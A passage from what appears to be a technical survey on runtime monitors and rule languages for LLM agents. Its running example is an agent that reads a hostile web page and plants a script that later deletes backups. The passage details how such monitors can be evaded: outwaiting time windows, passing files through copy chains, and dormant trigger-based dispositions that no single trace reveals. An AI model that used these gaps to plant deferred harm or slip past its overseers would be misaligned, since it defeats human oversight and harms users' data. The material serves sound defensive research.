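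Any safety property (a rule for which every violation shows in some finite prefix of the trace) that LTL can express has an equivalent of the form "always P", so this covers more rules than it may seem to. However, translating a rule into past operators can make it exponentially longer, so the savings are most dependable when the author writes the rule with past operators from the start.

### Sets of files in place of bits

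The monitors described so far watch one file that the rule's author can name in advance. But the original cleanup rule begins with "for every file", and an agent creates files whose names nobody knew beforehand. A first-order monitor handles this by storing the objects themselves. Some tools start a small automaton for each new object or combination of objects, which is fast but limits the rules they can check.

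Havelund, Peled and Ulus, in *First Order Temporal Logic Monitoring with BDDs*, describe a more general tool called DejaVu. It uses the same two arrays as the bit-based method, but each entry holds a set. For the cleanup rule, bit A becomes the set Written, and bit B becomes the set Approved:

- new Written = old Written, plus any file that the agent writes now;
- new Approved = old Approved, minus any file that the agent writes now, plus any file that the user approves now.

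When a file runs, the trace breaks the rule if the file is in Written but not in Approved. In the harmful run, f enters Written at e2 and never enters Approved, so the monitor reports the violation at e5.

DejaVu stores these sets as binary decision diagrams (BDDs), which are compact graphs for yes-or-no functions of bits. It numbers values in order of appearance, so the first three files a, b and c might become 000, 001 and 010. The set {a, c} is then the function that is true when the first and third bits are 0, so the diagram can leave out the middle bit. Twenty bits are enough for about a million values, and unused bits add little to the diagram. DejaVu always reserves one code for all values not seen so far, so it can represent an infinite set such as "every file that the agent has not written".

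According to Havelund and colleagues, one version of MonPoly, an earlier first-order monitor, instead stores finite tables and combines them with database operations. A finite table cannot list every file that the agent has not written, so this version restricts the use of "not". It can still check the cleanup rule by starting from the files that are running now and looking them up in the other tables. MonPoly also handles time limits, arithmetic comparisons and some future operators. The version of DejaVu in the paper lacks these and cannot efficiently test whether one value is smaller than another.

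Havelund and colleagues timed both tools on long traces that begin with many logins and file openings, to make the monitors store a lot of data. One rule allowed a user to access a file only if the user was logged in and the file was open. On about 11,000 events, MonPoly took 1.9 seconds and DejaVu took 3.1. On 1.1 million events, MonPoly took more than 16 hours and DejaVu took 37 seconds. So MonPoly's average time per event rose from about 0.2 to 53 milliseconds as it stored more data. For a rule about the order of items in a queue, MonPoly was somewhat faster, and DejaVu crashed on a trace of about 10,000 events.

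DejaVu's developers ran this comparison and designed the traces to strain storage. An agent that makes 300 calls a day would need more than a month to produce 11,000 events, so either tool would be fast enough for the simpler rule. The difference would matter more for a monitor that covers all the agents in a large company.

First-order monitors are complicated programs, and a bug that suppresses an alarm can easily go unnoticed. VeriMon addresses this risk for the kind of rules MonPoly checks. Its developers used Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that checks every step of a mathematical proof, to show that the monitoring algorithm's verdicts are correct under the logic's definitions. They then generated the executable monitor from the verified algorithm. The proof does not cover whether the predicates label events correctly, so VeriMon would still treat an event wrongly labelled as an approval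 as a real one.

### Memory during a dormant period

*Efficient runtime verification of first-order temporal properties* points out that monitoring a propositional rule, meaning one without variables such as "every file", takes only a fixed amount of memory. The memory a first-order monitor needs can keep growing. If the agent writes a thousand scripts during the dormant period, the monitor has to store their names because any of them might run later.

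A more compact encoding cannot remove this growth in general. Suppose the agent could write any of n files. At any moment, each file either has an unapproved version or does not, which gives 2ⁿ possible situations. Any two situations differ in at least one file, and if that file ran next, the monitor would have to give a different verdict in each. The monitor therefore needs a separate memory state for each situation, which takes at least n bits.

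The wording of the rule can still affect how much a monitor stores. With the two sets above, Written never shrinks, even if the user approves every script. A monitor based on R could keep just the unapproved files and drop each one when the user approves it, so only scripts that nobody approves would accumulate. If one agent wrote 1,000 scripts a day and nobody approved any of them, a year's worth of names at 100 bytes each would take only about 37 megabytes.

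Time windows limit this growth. If a rule applies only to files that the agent wrote within the last 24 hours, the monitor can delete older entries. It has to store a time with each entry, but this rule needs only the latest write time for each file. Memory then depends on how many files the agent writes in a day, rather than on how long the monitor has been running. If the window excludes recent writes, as in "between one and seven days ago", the monitor may need to store several write times per file, because a recent write does not replace an older one that is still within the window.

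Deleting old entries can defeat the purpose of the rule. If the agent writes the cleanup script on Wednesday and the rule covers only the last 24 hours, the monitor will have deleted the entry by Sunday and will let the script run. An attacker who knows the window can evade the rule by choosing a later start time. If the window applies to the approval instead, so that approvals expire after 24 hours, the monitor still catches the harmful script, but it also raises an alarm on the harmless twin, whose approval is several days old by Sunday.

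## Which rule languages can link an early step to a late one?

Under the cleanup rule, a file that the agent wrote may run only if the user has approved it and the agent has not changed it since. A language can express this rule only if it can refer to past events and require that they concern the same file. Several languages built for agents have only one of these features, and catching some harmful plans requires more than these two.

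### Rules about a single call

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduced a language in which each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. The trigger is an event, such as an attempt to transfer money, and the check is a list of predicates. If they are all true, the software applies the enforcement, which can be to stop the action, ask the user, have the model re-examine its choice or take a different action. In one example, the agent must ask the user before it sends money to anyone outside the family.

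The closest AgentSpec version of the cleanup rule would trigger when a script starts, check whether the agent wrote the file, and enforce the rule by asking the user. It would stop the harmful script, but it would also interrupt the harmless twin on Sunday, even though the user approved that script days earlier, because AgentSpec has no temporal operator for "unless the user has already approved it".

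A rule writer can get around this with a predicate that keeps its own list of approvals. Kekatos and colleagues accept that such custom code can check a limited history, but they object that every application then needs its own code, which is hard to audit or reuse.

Xiao and colleagues constructed four violations in which every call also occurs in some permitted trace:

- a refund before the required policy check;
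- a change to a file after a money-laundering check has frozen it;
- a third transfer where the limit is two;
- a message sent without a new confirmation after the agent has read untrusted content.

A guard that checks each call by itself must miss all four, because to catch any of them it would also have to block the same calls in the permitted traces.

### Order without objects

Propositional LTL adds order but has no variables. In it, the cleanup rule becomes:

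G((run ∧ O write) → (¬write S approve))

Here run is true when any file runs, and write and approve likewise apply to any file. As a result, approving an unrelated file g also allows f to run. The formula also blocks f if the user approves it and the agent then writes a harmless note, even though nobody has changed f.

Work on agents still uses propositional LTL. *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling under Long-Horizon Context Tasks* (2025) applies it to traces of tool calls. The contracts of Xiao and colleagues also reduce to propositional LTL once the monitor has evaluated the predicates. Each contract has an assumption about the agent's environment and a guarantee that the agent must keep if the assumption holds. For the cleanup script, the assumption could be that the approval service reports only real approvals, and the guarantee could be the cleanup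 rule. A forged approval would then count as a fault of the environment, not of the agent.

These contracts can link objects to a limited extent, because a predicate can compare an argument with a stored value. For example, a contract could store the name of the last approved file and allow only a file with that name to run. But if it stores only one name, approving file g after file f would erase the approval of f.

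Even a rule that needs no objects can miss a violation. For the fourth violation above, Xiao and colleagues give a formula equivalent to ¬send W confirm, which forbids sending before the first confirmation. The formula doesn't mention reading, so it still holds if the user confirms something and the agent then reads a hostile page and sends a message. With past operators, the intended rule is G((send ∧ O read) → (¬read S confirm)), where read means reading untrusted content.

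*An Approach to Checking Correctness for Agentic Systems* (2025) defines a rule language with operators borrowed from languages that engineers use to test chip designs. The expression a + b means that b occurs at the event right after a, and a >> b means that if a occurs, b must occur at the next event. The expression a * (n, m) means that a repeats between n and m times. One of the paper's rules requires that after a transfer to a "greeting" agent, the next two tool calls are the greeting and the transfer back.

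This suits short, fixed routines. For the cleanup script, whoever writes the rule would have to guess how many events could occur between the writing of the script and the approval. A rule that allowed 1,000 events would raise an alarm once that limit had passed, even if the script had never run.

### Naming the file

First-order temporal logic solves the problem of f and g by using a variable, as in "for every file f". Languages for agents provide such variables in different ways. *MENTOR* (2026) groups temporal rules by the type of object they concern and uses an expression for each tool to compute the object's identity from the call. A rule author could declare "file" as a type and use each file's path as its identity. But if f had a second path, such as a link, the approval and the run could appear to concern different files.

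Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, compare the arguments of two calls. In their language, Agent-C, a version of the cleanup rule is:

Before(run(file = f1), True, approve(file = f2), f1 == f2)

This rule requires every run of a file to be preceded by an approval of the same file. "True" means that the requirement applies whatever f1 is. Approving g no longer permits running f, but the rule corresponds to O approve(f), not ¬write(f) S approve(f), so it doesn't catch a rewrite of f after the approval. None of Agent-C's predicates can require that nothing happened between the approval and the run.

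Agent-C offers another way to catch the rewrite, because its conditions can query a tool's current state through functions that the tool's developers supply. An approval could record a hash (a short code computed from the file's contents), and the rule could require the same hash when the file runs.

Longer sequences are harder to specify. Agent-C's Seq predicate requires one call and then another. To specify three calls in order, Kamath and colleagues suggest joining several of these predicates: the first call before the second, the second before the third, and the first before the third. These conditions can all hold even if the three calls never occur in that order. Suppose a rule is meant to detect a fetch, then a write, then a run, and the agent writes f, fetches a web page, runs f and then writes f again. A fetch comes before a write, a write before a run and a fetch before a run, but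 the agent fetched the page only after writing the version of f that it ran. A language with nested temporal operators avoids this problem because each operator starts from the event that the previous one matched.

Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, allow variables that range over values found in the trace. Their language has no past operators, but the future form of the cleanup rule needs none:

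∀x ∈ Files. G(write(x) → (¬run(x) W approve(x)))

AgentLTL's built-in predicates make this difficult because they describe the whole trace, not the current event. Before(approve, run) compares the first approval with the first run, so once it is true, later rewrites don't change it. Called(cite) is true at every position if the agent calls the citation tool anywhere in the trace, so G(Called(search) → F Called(cite)) holds even when the only citation comes before the search. Elkoussy and Perez intend a rule of this form to require a later citation. To make the cleanup rule work, its author would have to write custom predicates, which can use the current position, for write(x), run(x) and approve(x).

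### Deadlines and totals

Even if the rule has a variable for the file, an approval never expires if nobody changes the file. Metric first-order temporal logic attaches time intervals to the operators, so the last part of the cleanup rule can become ¬write(f) S[0, 7 days] approve(f), which makes the approval expire after a week. *From Complex Event Processing to Simple Event Processing* (2017) describes the version that the monitor MonPoly uses, in which each event is a small database that formulas can query. For example, withdraw(u, a) is true if user u withdraws amount a at that event.

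Counting the steps between two events does not measure the time between them. AgentLTL can require one call to occur within a given number of steps of another, but in the cleanup trace the report (e4) and the run (e5) are adjacent events several days apart. ContrAgent, built by Xiao and colleagues, has a predicate for the time since an event, although its formal definition does not include time.

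Long time limits in rules can slow some monitors. *Reelay* (2026) compares a new first-order monitor with DejaVu. Both slowed down as the time limits grew, but DejaVu slowed much more and did not finish both timed benchmarks before the timeout.

An approval that hasn't expired can still allow gradual harm. Suppose the user approves a script that deletes the oldest backup, and the agent schedules it every night without making new backups. Each run satisfies the cleanup rule, but eventually no backups remain. A rule against this has to count deletions, for example by allowing at most two in any seven days.

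*Specification-Driven Predictive Business Process Monitoring* (2019) reviews temporal languages that count events or add up values. It points out that formulas in one family of these languages first collect the matching records as a set, so identical records merge unless each has a unique identifier. Two deletions of 10 gigabytes could then add up to 10 gigabytes instead of 20, and an attacker who always deleted the same amount could stay under a limit on total deletions.

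A ContrAgent rule can limit the number of deletions, but each counter covers only one session. An agent that deletes one backup per session would never reach a limit of two unless someone carried the count over from one session to the next.

*AgentCap* (2026) puts such limits into permissions. Each grant specifies an action and a resource, and can also include required earlier steps, a budget and an expiry time. A grant for the cleanup script could allow one run within a week of the user's approval. AgentCap's analyser also looks for permissions that no agent could use because their conditions conflict.

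Arithmetic in a rule makes it harder to reach a verdict early, because the monitor has to work out whether any future values could still satisfy the rule. *Monitoring Data-aware Temporal Properties (Extended Version)* (2026) shows how to do this for a class of rules that combine arithmetic with database lookups. The method does not yet cover databases that change during the run.

### Scripts that pass through other files

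Suppose the agent writes f, a synchronisation program copies f to g, and the scheduler runs g. The agent never wrote g, so O write(g) is false and the cleanup rule asks for nothing. The author could extend the rule to cover any file copied from one that the agent wrote:

∃y O(copy(y, g) ∧ O write(y))

Here ∃y means "there is a file y", and copy(y, g) means that something copies y to g. The formula handles one copy. Each additional copy needs another layer of the same kind, so any formula written this way fails when the chain has more copies than the formula has layers.

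Rewriting the formula cannot fix this. Suppose the agent's file is in the left folder and the user's file is in the right. Every night a program copies both files under new names, and on some nights it also swaps the copies between the folders. After many nights, the file on the left is a copy of the agent's file if the number of swaps is even, and of the user's if it is odd. A formula that could trace a file through any number of copies could therefore determine whether the number of swaps is even.

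No formula of first-order temporal logic can do this for traces of every length. Beyond some fixed number of swaps, a formula of a given size cannot distinguish n swaps from n + 1. Wolper showed in 1983 that propositional LTL has limits of this kind. *An extension of first-order LTL with rules with application to runtime verification* (Havelund and Peled) shows a similar weakness in first-order LTL.

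The remedy is recursion, which means defining a predicate partly in terms of itself. Let Derived(x) mean that the current contents of x come from a file that the agent wrote. After each event, Derived(x) is true in any of these cases:

- the agent has just written x;
- something has just copied y to x, and Derived(y) was true before;
- Derived(x) was true before, and nothing has just been copied over x.

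A monitor can store Derived as one set of files and update it at every event, however long the chain gets. The corrected rule then uses Derived(f) in place of O write(f), and a copy over f cancels the approval just as a rewrite does. Havelund and Peled extended DejaVu with rules of this kind. In *Verified First-Order Monitoring with Recursive Rules*, Zingg, Krstić and colleagues added recursive definitions to metric first-order temporal logic and to VeriMon, the monitor with a machine-checked proof of correctness, and extended the proof to cover them.

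Datalog, a database query language, supports recursive rules, which can link an early event to a late one through any number of steps. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) uses it in a system called FORGE. Two of FORGE's rules mark an event as "tainted" if it is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event. Another rule blocks any message to an outsider that is tainted and carries sensitive data. Datalog always reaches an answer on a finite set of facts, and for a fixed policy the time grows at most polynomially with the number of facts. By contrast, *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) compares each flow pattern only with paths of the same length, so a three-step pattern does not match a four-step path.

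In FORGE, one event depends on another if the earlier one may have influenced it, so once an agent has read a hostile page, everything it does afterwards can depend on that page. Both versions of the cleanup script would be tainted because both agents fetched the page. Distinguishing them requires a further condition, such as the user's approval.

A narrower approach is to label the data, as *SPA* (2026) does for agents whose stored data persists between requests. The agent first writes a plan in a small language whose steps can refer to stored values but cannot calculate with them or insert them into text templates. The language also keeps every condition explicit, because a condition can leak information without copying anything. For example, if an agent runs one script when a secret is "yes" and another when it is "no", which script runs reveals the secret.

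Labels also have to be removed at some point, or everything would eventually carry one. In an example from *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026), an agent runs a command meant to remove the sensitive parts of a file before other steps use it. The system assigns probabilities to the basic facts and applies Datalog rules to them to estimate whether the final result is still sensitive.

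A less demanding method is to look for matching text. Xiao and colleagues treat the target of a call as untrusted if it appears in a tool's output but not in the user's message. This check still works if the agent adds text around a copied address, but not if the model rewrites the information. For example, it would miss the connection if the agent translated the web page's deletion command into another programming language.

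### Agents with separate histories

When several agents work at once, a log can put their events in an order that none of them could have known. Suppose a Reviewer agent approves f, then finds the deletion command and withdraws its approval. A Runner agent receives the approval and starts f before the withdrawal arrives. In a combined log sorted by time, the withdrawal comes before the run, so an ordinary monitor reports a violation even though the Runner acted correctly on what it had received.

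Bollig (2026), in *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows*, discusses a case like this in which one agent tests code and another merges it. His logic evaluates a condition using only the events that could have influenced the current decision. Besides S and an operator for the previous event, it has @A(p), which means that p holds at the latest event of agent A that is visible from here. The expression @A.x gives the value of variable x at that event. The Runner's condition could be:

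@Reviewer.file = file ∧ @Reviewer((status ≠ withdrawn ∧ status ≠ pending) S status = approved)

The first part checks that the Reviewer's latest visible decision concerns the file that is about to run. The second checks that the Reviewer approved the file and, as far as the Runner can know, has not since withdrawn the approval or started a new review. The S operator follows the Reviewer's own history, so the order in which messages reached the Runner doesn't matter.

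To evaluate such conditions, each agent keeps a count, for every other agent, of the events it has information about. It attaches these counts to its messages, along with the latest truth values of the parts of each formula. A receiver copies the information about an agent only if the sender's count for that agent is higher than its own, so a delayed message cannot overwrite newer information. Bollig proved that the monitor's results match the logic's definitions and checked the core of the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. In the code-review example, the monitor took about 0.05 to 0.07 milliseconds per event and added 1.2 kilobytes to each message. In another test, going from 2 to 32 agents raised the added data from 1.1 to 17 kilobytes.

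In the Runner example, this condition lets f run, and the backups are lost. The logic is therefore suited to judging whether an agent acted properly on the information it had, but a central monitor that learned of the withdrawal sooner could prevent more harm. The logic also relies on messages to connect agents. If one agent leaves a script in a shared folder and another picks it up, the logic can't link the two unless the software records those steps as messages.

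Writing these conditions takes care. Bollig asked a coding agent to produce one in three runs, and in one of them the agent first put S outside the @ operator, which made the formula follow the wrong agent's history. The coding agent caught the mistake with its own tests and corrected the formula.

### Influence and possibility

Some questions remain out of reach for any rule about a single trace. Suppose a hostile page makes the agent start the cleanup at 03:17 because those digits are part of a password. The trace shows an ordinary start time. To establish that the page influenced it, someone would have to compare this run with another in which the page was different and everything else was the same. The requirement could read:

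for all traces t and t′: if t and t′ differ only in the page, the agent's actions are the same in both

Clarkson and Schneider called such requirements hyperproperties. A property classifies each trace as good or bad on its own, whereas a hyperproperty applies to a set of traces. Here, either trace would be acceptable by itself, but the two together violate the requirement.

A monitor could create the second trace by running the agent again. Xiao and colleagues cite a defence called MELON, which detects injected instructions by repeating the run with the user's request masked. If the agent still makes the same calls, the user's request probably did not cause them. But language models often choose their output partly at random, so two runs can differ even when the page has no influence. A fair comparison would need many runs or a way to fix the random choices. Taint rules avoid the second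 run by treating every possible influence as a real one, but they also flag harmless cases.

The statement "This script could delete the backups" raises a different problem, because it concerns a future that may never happen. Branching-time logic can express such statements. EF p means that p holds at some point in at least one possible future, and AG p means that p holds at every point of every possible future. AG EF restore therefore expresses the requirement that the user can always restore the backups.

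No LTL formula can express the requirement that the user can always restore the backups. Consider two computers that are identical except that the user can restore the backups at any moment on the first, but never on the second. The user of the first may never choose to restore them, so every trace of the second computer is also a possible trace of the first. Any LTL formula that holds on all traces of the first therefore holds on all traces of the second, although only the first meets the requirement.

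To check a branching-time formula, a tool needs a model of what could happen next, and nobody has a complete one for a language model. Building one is more realistic for the cleanup script, because f and the scheduler are ordinary programs. A tool could analyse f when the agent writes it and add a predicate such as can_delete_backups(f) to the trace for a temporal rule to use. For the agent's own choices, Xiao and colleagues cite ProbGuard, which estimates future risk from a learned model of the agent and intervenes when that risk exceeds a threshold.

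### How the agent languages compare

The languages also differ in whether they can require a later action, such as a report on every scheduled job. Agent-C does this with an After predicate. If the model tries to finish while a required call is missing, the session ends in an error state. ContrAgent reminds the agent of unfinished duties at the end of the session, and AgentLTL checks such rules only once the trace is complete. An AgentSpec rule can run when the agent finishes, but a custom predicate would have to check whether the report was sent. Xiao and colleagues point out that FORGE policies cannot require a follow-up, because FORGE only permits or denies the current action.

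| Language | Binds objects | Measures time | Follows data | Demands future actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Only in custom predicates | No | Only in custom predicates | Only in custom predicates, when the agent finishes |
| Agent-C | Yes, between two calls | No | From one call to another | Yes |
| AgentLTL | Yes, but order needs custom predicates | In steps | From tool results to the final answer | Yes |
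| ContrAgent | By comparison with stored values | Yes, outside the formal definition | By matching values | Yes |
| Expression language of 2025 | Only in custom predicates | In events | No | Yes, within a set number of events |
| FORGE | Yes | No time operators | Yes, through any number of steps | No |

For the original cleanup script, Agent-C is enough if approvals record a hash of the file, as is AgentLTL with the right custom predicates. If other programs copy the script before it runs, the rule needs recursion, which only FORGE supports among these six languages. But FORGE could not also require the agent to report the scheduled job. Metric first-order temporal logic with recursive definitions can express both requirements if the report has a deadline.

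## What can a monitor know before the harm happens, and what can it never know?

Even a precisely written rule can go without a verdict forever, because a monitor has only a prefix of the trace (the events so far) and the rest could go many ways. For deferred harm, the monitor often can't reach a verdict until the harm happens.

### Good and bad prefixes

Endless traces are the easiest place to start, because an agent that keeps running has no natural last event. A property is the set of endless traces that satisfy a rule. Bauer and colleagues, following Kupferman and Vardi, call a prefix bad for a property if every continuation violates the property, and good if every continuation satisfies it. For the rule G ¬delete, where delete is true when the agent deletes a backup, any prefix that contains a deletion is bad, because no later event can undo the violation, but no prefix is good, because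 a deletion could always come next.

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave the definitions that researchers still use:

- P is a safety property if every trace that violates P has a bad prefix.
- P is a liveness property if no prefix is bad for P, so that every prefix has some continuation that satisfies P.

G ¬delete is a safety property. F report is a liveness property, because an agent that has stayed silent for a year could still report tomorrow. F report is also a co-safety property, which means that every trace that satisfies it has a good prefix. Any prefix that contains a report is good, because nothing the agent does later can violate the property. This combination is unusual. According to *Monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2010), most liveness properties may have neither good nor bad prefixes.

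Many rules combine a safety property with a liveness property. The formula ¬run(f) U approve(f), where U means "until", requires that f does not run before the user approves it, which is a safety property, and that the user eventually approves it, which is a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property P is the intersection of a safety property S and a liveness property L. S contains the traces that have no bad prefix for P, and L contains the traces in P plus all traces that have a bad prefix for P.

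- A trace in both S and L has no bad prefix, so it must be in P. Every trace in P is in both.
- S is a safety property, because a trace outside S has a bad prefix, and every continuation of that prefix is outside S too.
- L is a liveness property, because all continuations of a bad prefix are in L, and any other prefix has a continuation in P.

A monitor with enough memory can therefore catch every violation of S, but no violation of L on an endless trace.

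### Undecided, and currently satisfied

Bauer and colleagues define a monitor that returns "violated" on a bad prefix, "satisfied" on a good one, and "undecided" on all others. They argue that a monitor limited to true and false would mislead. Until f runs or the user approves it, ¬run(f) U approve(f) could still be satisfied or violated, so either answer might turn out to be wrong.

"Undecided" can hide useful information, though. In the cleanup story, the rule G(schedule(f) → F report(f)) is undecided both after e3, when a report is due, and after e4, when the agent has sent it. A four-valued monitor replaces "undecided" with the answer that would hold if the trace stopped there, so its verdict is "currently violated" after e3 and "currently satisfied" after e4. Xiao and colleagues use such verdicts for agents, and their live checker blocks a call only when the violation has become permanent.

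Provisional verdicts can be arbitrary. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) describes a light that alternates between on and off, and a rule that it must be on infinitely often. The light satisfies the rule, but the provisional verdict flips at every event because it depends only on the most recent event.

### Rules that never get a verdict

The rule about the light has the form G F p, which means that p happens again and again forever. A monitor can never tell from a prefix whether such a rule will be satisfied, because p could still hold at every later event, which satisfies the rule, or at none, which violates it.

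Amjad and colleagues give an equally short proof that a monitor can never reach a verdict on G(request → F response). Any prefix can continue with responses for ever, which satisfies the rule, or with requests for ever and no response, which violates it, so no prefix is good or bad. Rules of this sort are common in practice, which helps to explain why so many of the real specifications Bauer and colleagues tried can never get a verdict.

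Pnueli and Zaks (2006) defined monitorability relative to a prefix: a property is monitorable after u if some finite continuation of u is good or bad. Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues (2019) note in *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* that later authors extended this definition to whole properties, some requiring monitorability after every prefix and others after at least one. Bauer and colleagues require it after every prefix, and call a prefix "ugly" if no continuation of it can lead to a verdict.

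The two readings differ on a rule such as "either the user approves before the agent runs anything, or the agent makes backups infinitely often". If the user approves first, the monitor reports "satisfied". If the agent runs something first, only the part about backups is left, and the monitor can stop because it will never reach a verdict. *Towards Partial Monitoring* (Ferrando and Cardoso, 2021) argues that properties outside the strict definition can still give useful partial monitors, and this rule is an example.

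The table uses the strict reading. Here backup is true when the agent makes a backup.

| Rule on endless traces | Final "violated" | Final "satisfied" | Monitorable |
|---|---|---|---|
| G ¬delete | At the first deletion | Never | Yes |
| F report | Never | At the first report | Yes |
| G ¬delete ∧ F report | At the first deletion | Never | Yes |
| G F backup | Never | Never | No |
| G(schedule(f) → F report(f)) | Never | Never | No |

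The third row shows that a monitor can miss violations of a monitorable rule. An agent that deletes nothing and never reports breaks the rule, but the monitor never reaches a verdict. The rule counts as monitorable only because a deletion would always be enough for a verdict. Aceto and colleagues therefore rank properties by what their monitors guarantee. The weakest useful guarantee is that a verdict is possible on some trace. A stronger one is that a verdict always remains possible, and stronger still is that the monitor reports every violation, or every satisfaction. Havelund and Peled, in *On monitoring linear temporal properties*, classify properties similarly, by whether violations can always, sometimes or never be detected in finite time, and likewise for satisfactions.

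None of these guarantees includes a time limit. A monitor can report every violation and still report each one too late to help.

### What the end of a session or a deadline changes

Aceto and colleagues point out that all properties become monitorable if every trace is finite and the monitor can tell when it ends, because the monitor can wait and evaluate the rule on the complete trace. Xiao and colleagues rely on this when they replay recorded sessions. They prove that, as long as a contract's assumption holds, the live check and the replay give the same verdict on any guarantee that is a safety property. The verdicts can differ when a report is missing, which only the replay marks as a failure.

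A trace that may stop at any moment is harder to monitor than one with a marked end. Aceto and colleagues show that no monitor can report every satisfaction and every violation of a rule on such traces, unless the rule has the same answer on every trace. Because the run might stop before its first event, the monitor would have to give its final verdict on the empty trace, and that verdict would have to stay correct whatever events followed.

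A monitor that stops at the end of a session can give false reassurance about deferred harm. If it closes the cleanup trace at e4, it gives the rule "no backup is ever deleted" the final verdict "satisfied", which is correct for the session but wrong about the script.

A deadline also lets a monitor reach a verdict. The rule that the agent must report every scheduled job within 24 hours is a safety property, because once 24 hours have passed without a report, nothing later in the trace can undo the violation. The monitor needs its own clock, since an agent that does nothing produces no event to mark the end of the 24 hours. The deadline also means that a report after 25 hours breaks the rule. Similarly, a monitor can confirm that a planted script did no harm within seven days, but the script may still do harm after that.

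### Deferred harm gets its verdict when it happens

The most direct description of deferred harm is:

D = F(plant ∧ F harm)

Here plant is true of a planting step and harm of a harmful event. D holds if the agent plants something at some point and harm occurs then or later. It is a co-safety property, so in theory it is as easy to monitor as F report. But no monitor can confirm it early:

1. Let u be any prefix in which no harm has occurred at or after a planting step.
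2. If the agent can still refrain, u has a continuation without any harmful event. D is false on that trace, so u is not good.
3. The agent can also still plant something and do harm, which makes D true. So u is not bad either.
4. The verdict on u is therefore "undecided". The first prefix with the verdict "satisfied" ends with the harmful event.

In the cleanup story, the planting step is e2, but the monitor reaches its verdict only at e6, when the deletion happens. Monitoring the prohibition ¬D instead of D does not produce an earlier verdict, because ¬D is a safety property whose first bad prefix also ends at e6. From e1 to e5, a four-valued monitor reports that ¬D is "currently satisfied", just as it does on a run where the agent plants nothing.

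At e2, the monitor has to record that a planting step has occurred, because from then on a single harmful event would satisfy D. An operator could ask to see this record as a warning that the run is one event away from harm. How useful the warning is depends on how plant is defined. If plant is true whenever the agent writes a file that outlasts the session, the warning also appears for the harmless twin and for most ordinary coding work. If plant is true only of scripts that will delete the backups, the predicate already identifies the harmful script at e2, without any temporal logic.

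### Forbidding an earlier step

The approval rule for the cleanup script fires at e5, one event before the deletion, which may seem to contradict the proof. It doesn't, because the approval rule is a different property. It forbids running a script without a current approval, and the agent breaks it by doing just that, whatever the script does next. Rules that forbid still earlier steps fire earlier:

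| What the rule forbids | Verdict in the harmful run | A harmless run that also breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting backups with a planted script | e6 | None, if the predicates are accurate |
| Running an agent's script without a current approval | e5 | An unapproved script deletes only old logs |
| Scheduling an agent's script without a current approval | e3 | The user approves the harmless script on Saturday, after the agent has scheduled it |
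| Writing any script after reading an outside page | e2 | The twin |

The last column cannot be empty for an early rule, because such a rule has to forbid some harmless runs. If a monitor correctly reports a final violation at a prefix u, every continuation of u breaks the rule. If the harm has not happened yet and the agent can still refrain, at least one of those continuations is harmless. How much this matters depends on how often agents take the forbidden step for good reasons.

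An early rule can also miss harm that a later one catches. For example, the user might approve a harmless script f, which the agent schedules and then rewrites on Friday. The scheduling rule doesn't fire, because the approval was current when the agent scheduled f. The rule about running the script still fires on Sunday.

### Assuming what the system will do

The proof requires that the agent can still refrain. If the monitor's designers know that the agent can't, the monitor can give an earlier verdict on D without a new rule.

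In *Runtime Verification*, Bollig (2026) gives the monitor a model of the system, which is a set of traces that the system can produce. The monitor ignores all continuations outside the model. In one example, a system behaves normally for a while, then emits either an error or a recovery signal, and never emits either again. Once the recovery signal arrives, a monitor with the model can confirm that no error will occur, which no monitor could ever do without it.

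The agent in the cleanup story has finished by Sunday, and what remains is a scheduler and a script, both of them ordinary programs. Suppose that the designers assume the following:

- the scheduler starts every job at its set time;
- f contains a command that deletes the backups under all conditions;
- nobody cancels the job or changes the file.

After e3, every trace that fits these assumptions contains the deletion, so the monitor can report D as satisfied several days before the loss.

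Someone has to supply the model, and the verdict's accuracy depends on it. If the server is switched off on Sunday, the early verdict was wrong. A false assumption can also hide harm. If the model assumes that nobody can change an approved file, a monitor may report that a script is safe on the day it is approved and miss Friday's rewrite. Bollig proves that a verdict never changes once given, but only for observations that the model allows.

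An operator who cancels the job in response to the alarm makes the third assumption false, so an early verdict of this kind is better read as "the backups will be lost unless someone intervenes".

Researchers have built such monitors for conventional systems. *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (2024) describes one that represents the assumptions as timed automata (automata with clocks). In the paper's experiments, assumptions led to earlier verdicts and allowed the monitor to reach verdicts on properties about events it could not observe. *Symbolic Runtime Verification for Monitoring under Uncertainties and Assumptions* (Kallwies, Leucker and Sánchez, 2022) uses declared assumptions to get more precise verdicts when input values are inexact or missing. Its case studies are car-emission tests and heart-rate monitoring.

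Sound assumptions about the agent itself are much harder to find. For example, a monitor can't assume that an agent will follow a hostile instruction it has read, because the wide spread in the Sleeper Attack results showed that this is false for many models. Predictive monitors replace the assumption with a model learned from past runs. They output a probability of harm, which is weaker than a verdict about every continuation.

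### Two agents with the same trace

Suppose agent A will delete the backups if it receives a message saying the audit is over, while agent B would reply to the same message with a report. Until the message arrives, both agents behave identically and produce the same trace, u.

A monitor computes its verdict from the trace, so given u, it returns the same verdict for A and B. An alarm would be false for B, and silence would give no warning about A. This holds for any rule language and any amount of computing power, including when the monitor is a second language model that reads the trace. Randomness in the agents' choices does not help either, because A and B are equally likely to produce u if they choose their actions with the same probabilities until the message arrives.

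Waiting may not help. If the message never arrives, A's trace never contains a deletion, and A has broken no rule about its own run. A and B differ in what they would have done in other circumstances. That difference depends on the whole set of runs each agent could produce, and a trace is only one of those runs.

Under Alpern and Schneider's definitions, a program has a property only if all its runs do, so "agent A never deletes backups" is a claim about every run of A. One trace containing a deletion is enough to refute it, but a monitor can't confirm it by observing a trace without one. Model checking could confirm it only with a usable model of the agent, which nobody has.

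Testers can produce more traces by sending possible trigger messages to A. This will reveal the disposition if they try the right message, but otherwise they learn little. Sleeper Attack retried failed attacks in a fresh session and some succeeded, so an agent that had done no harm in the first session could still be ready to do it in the next.

### When traces that look alike need different answers

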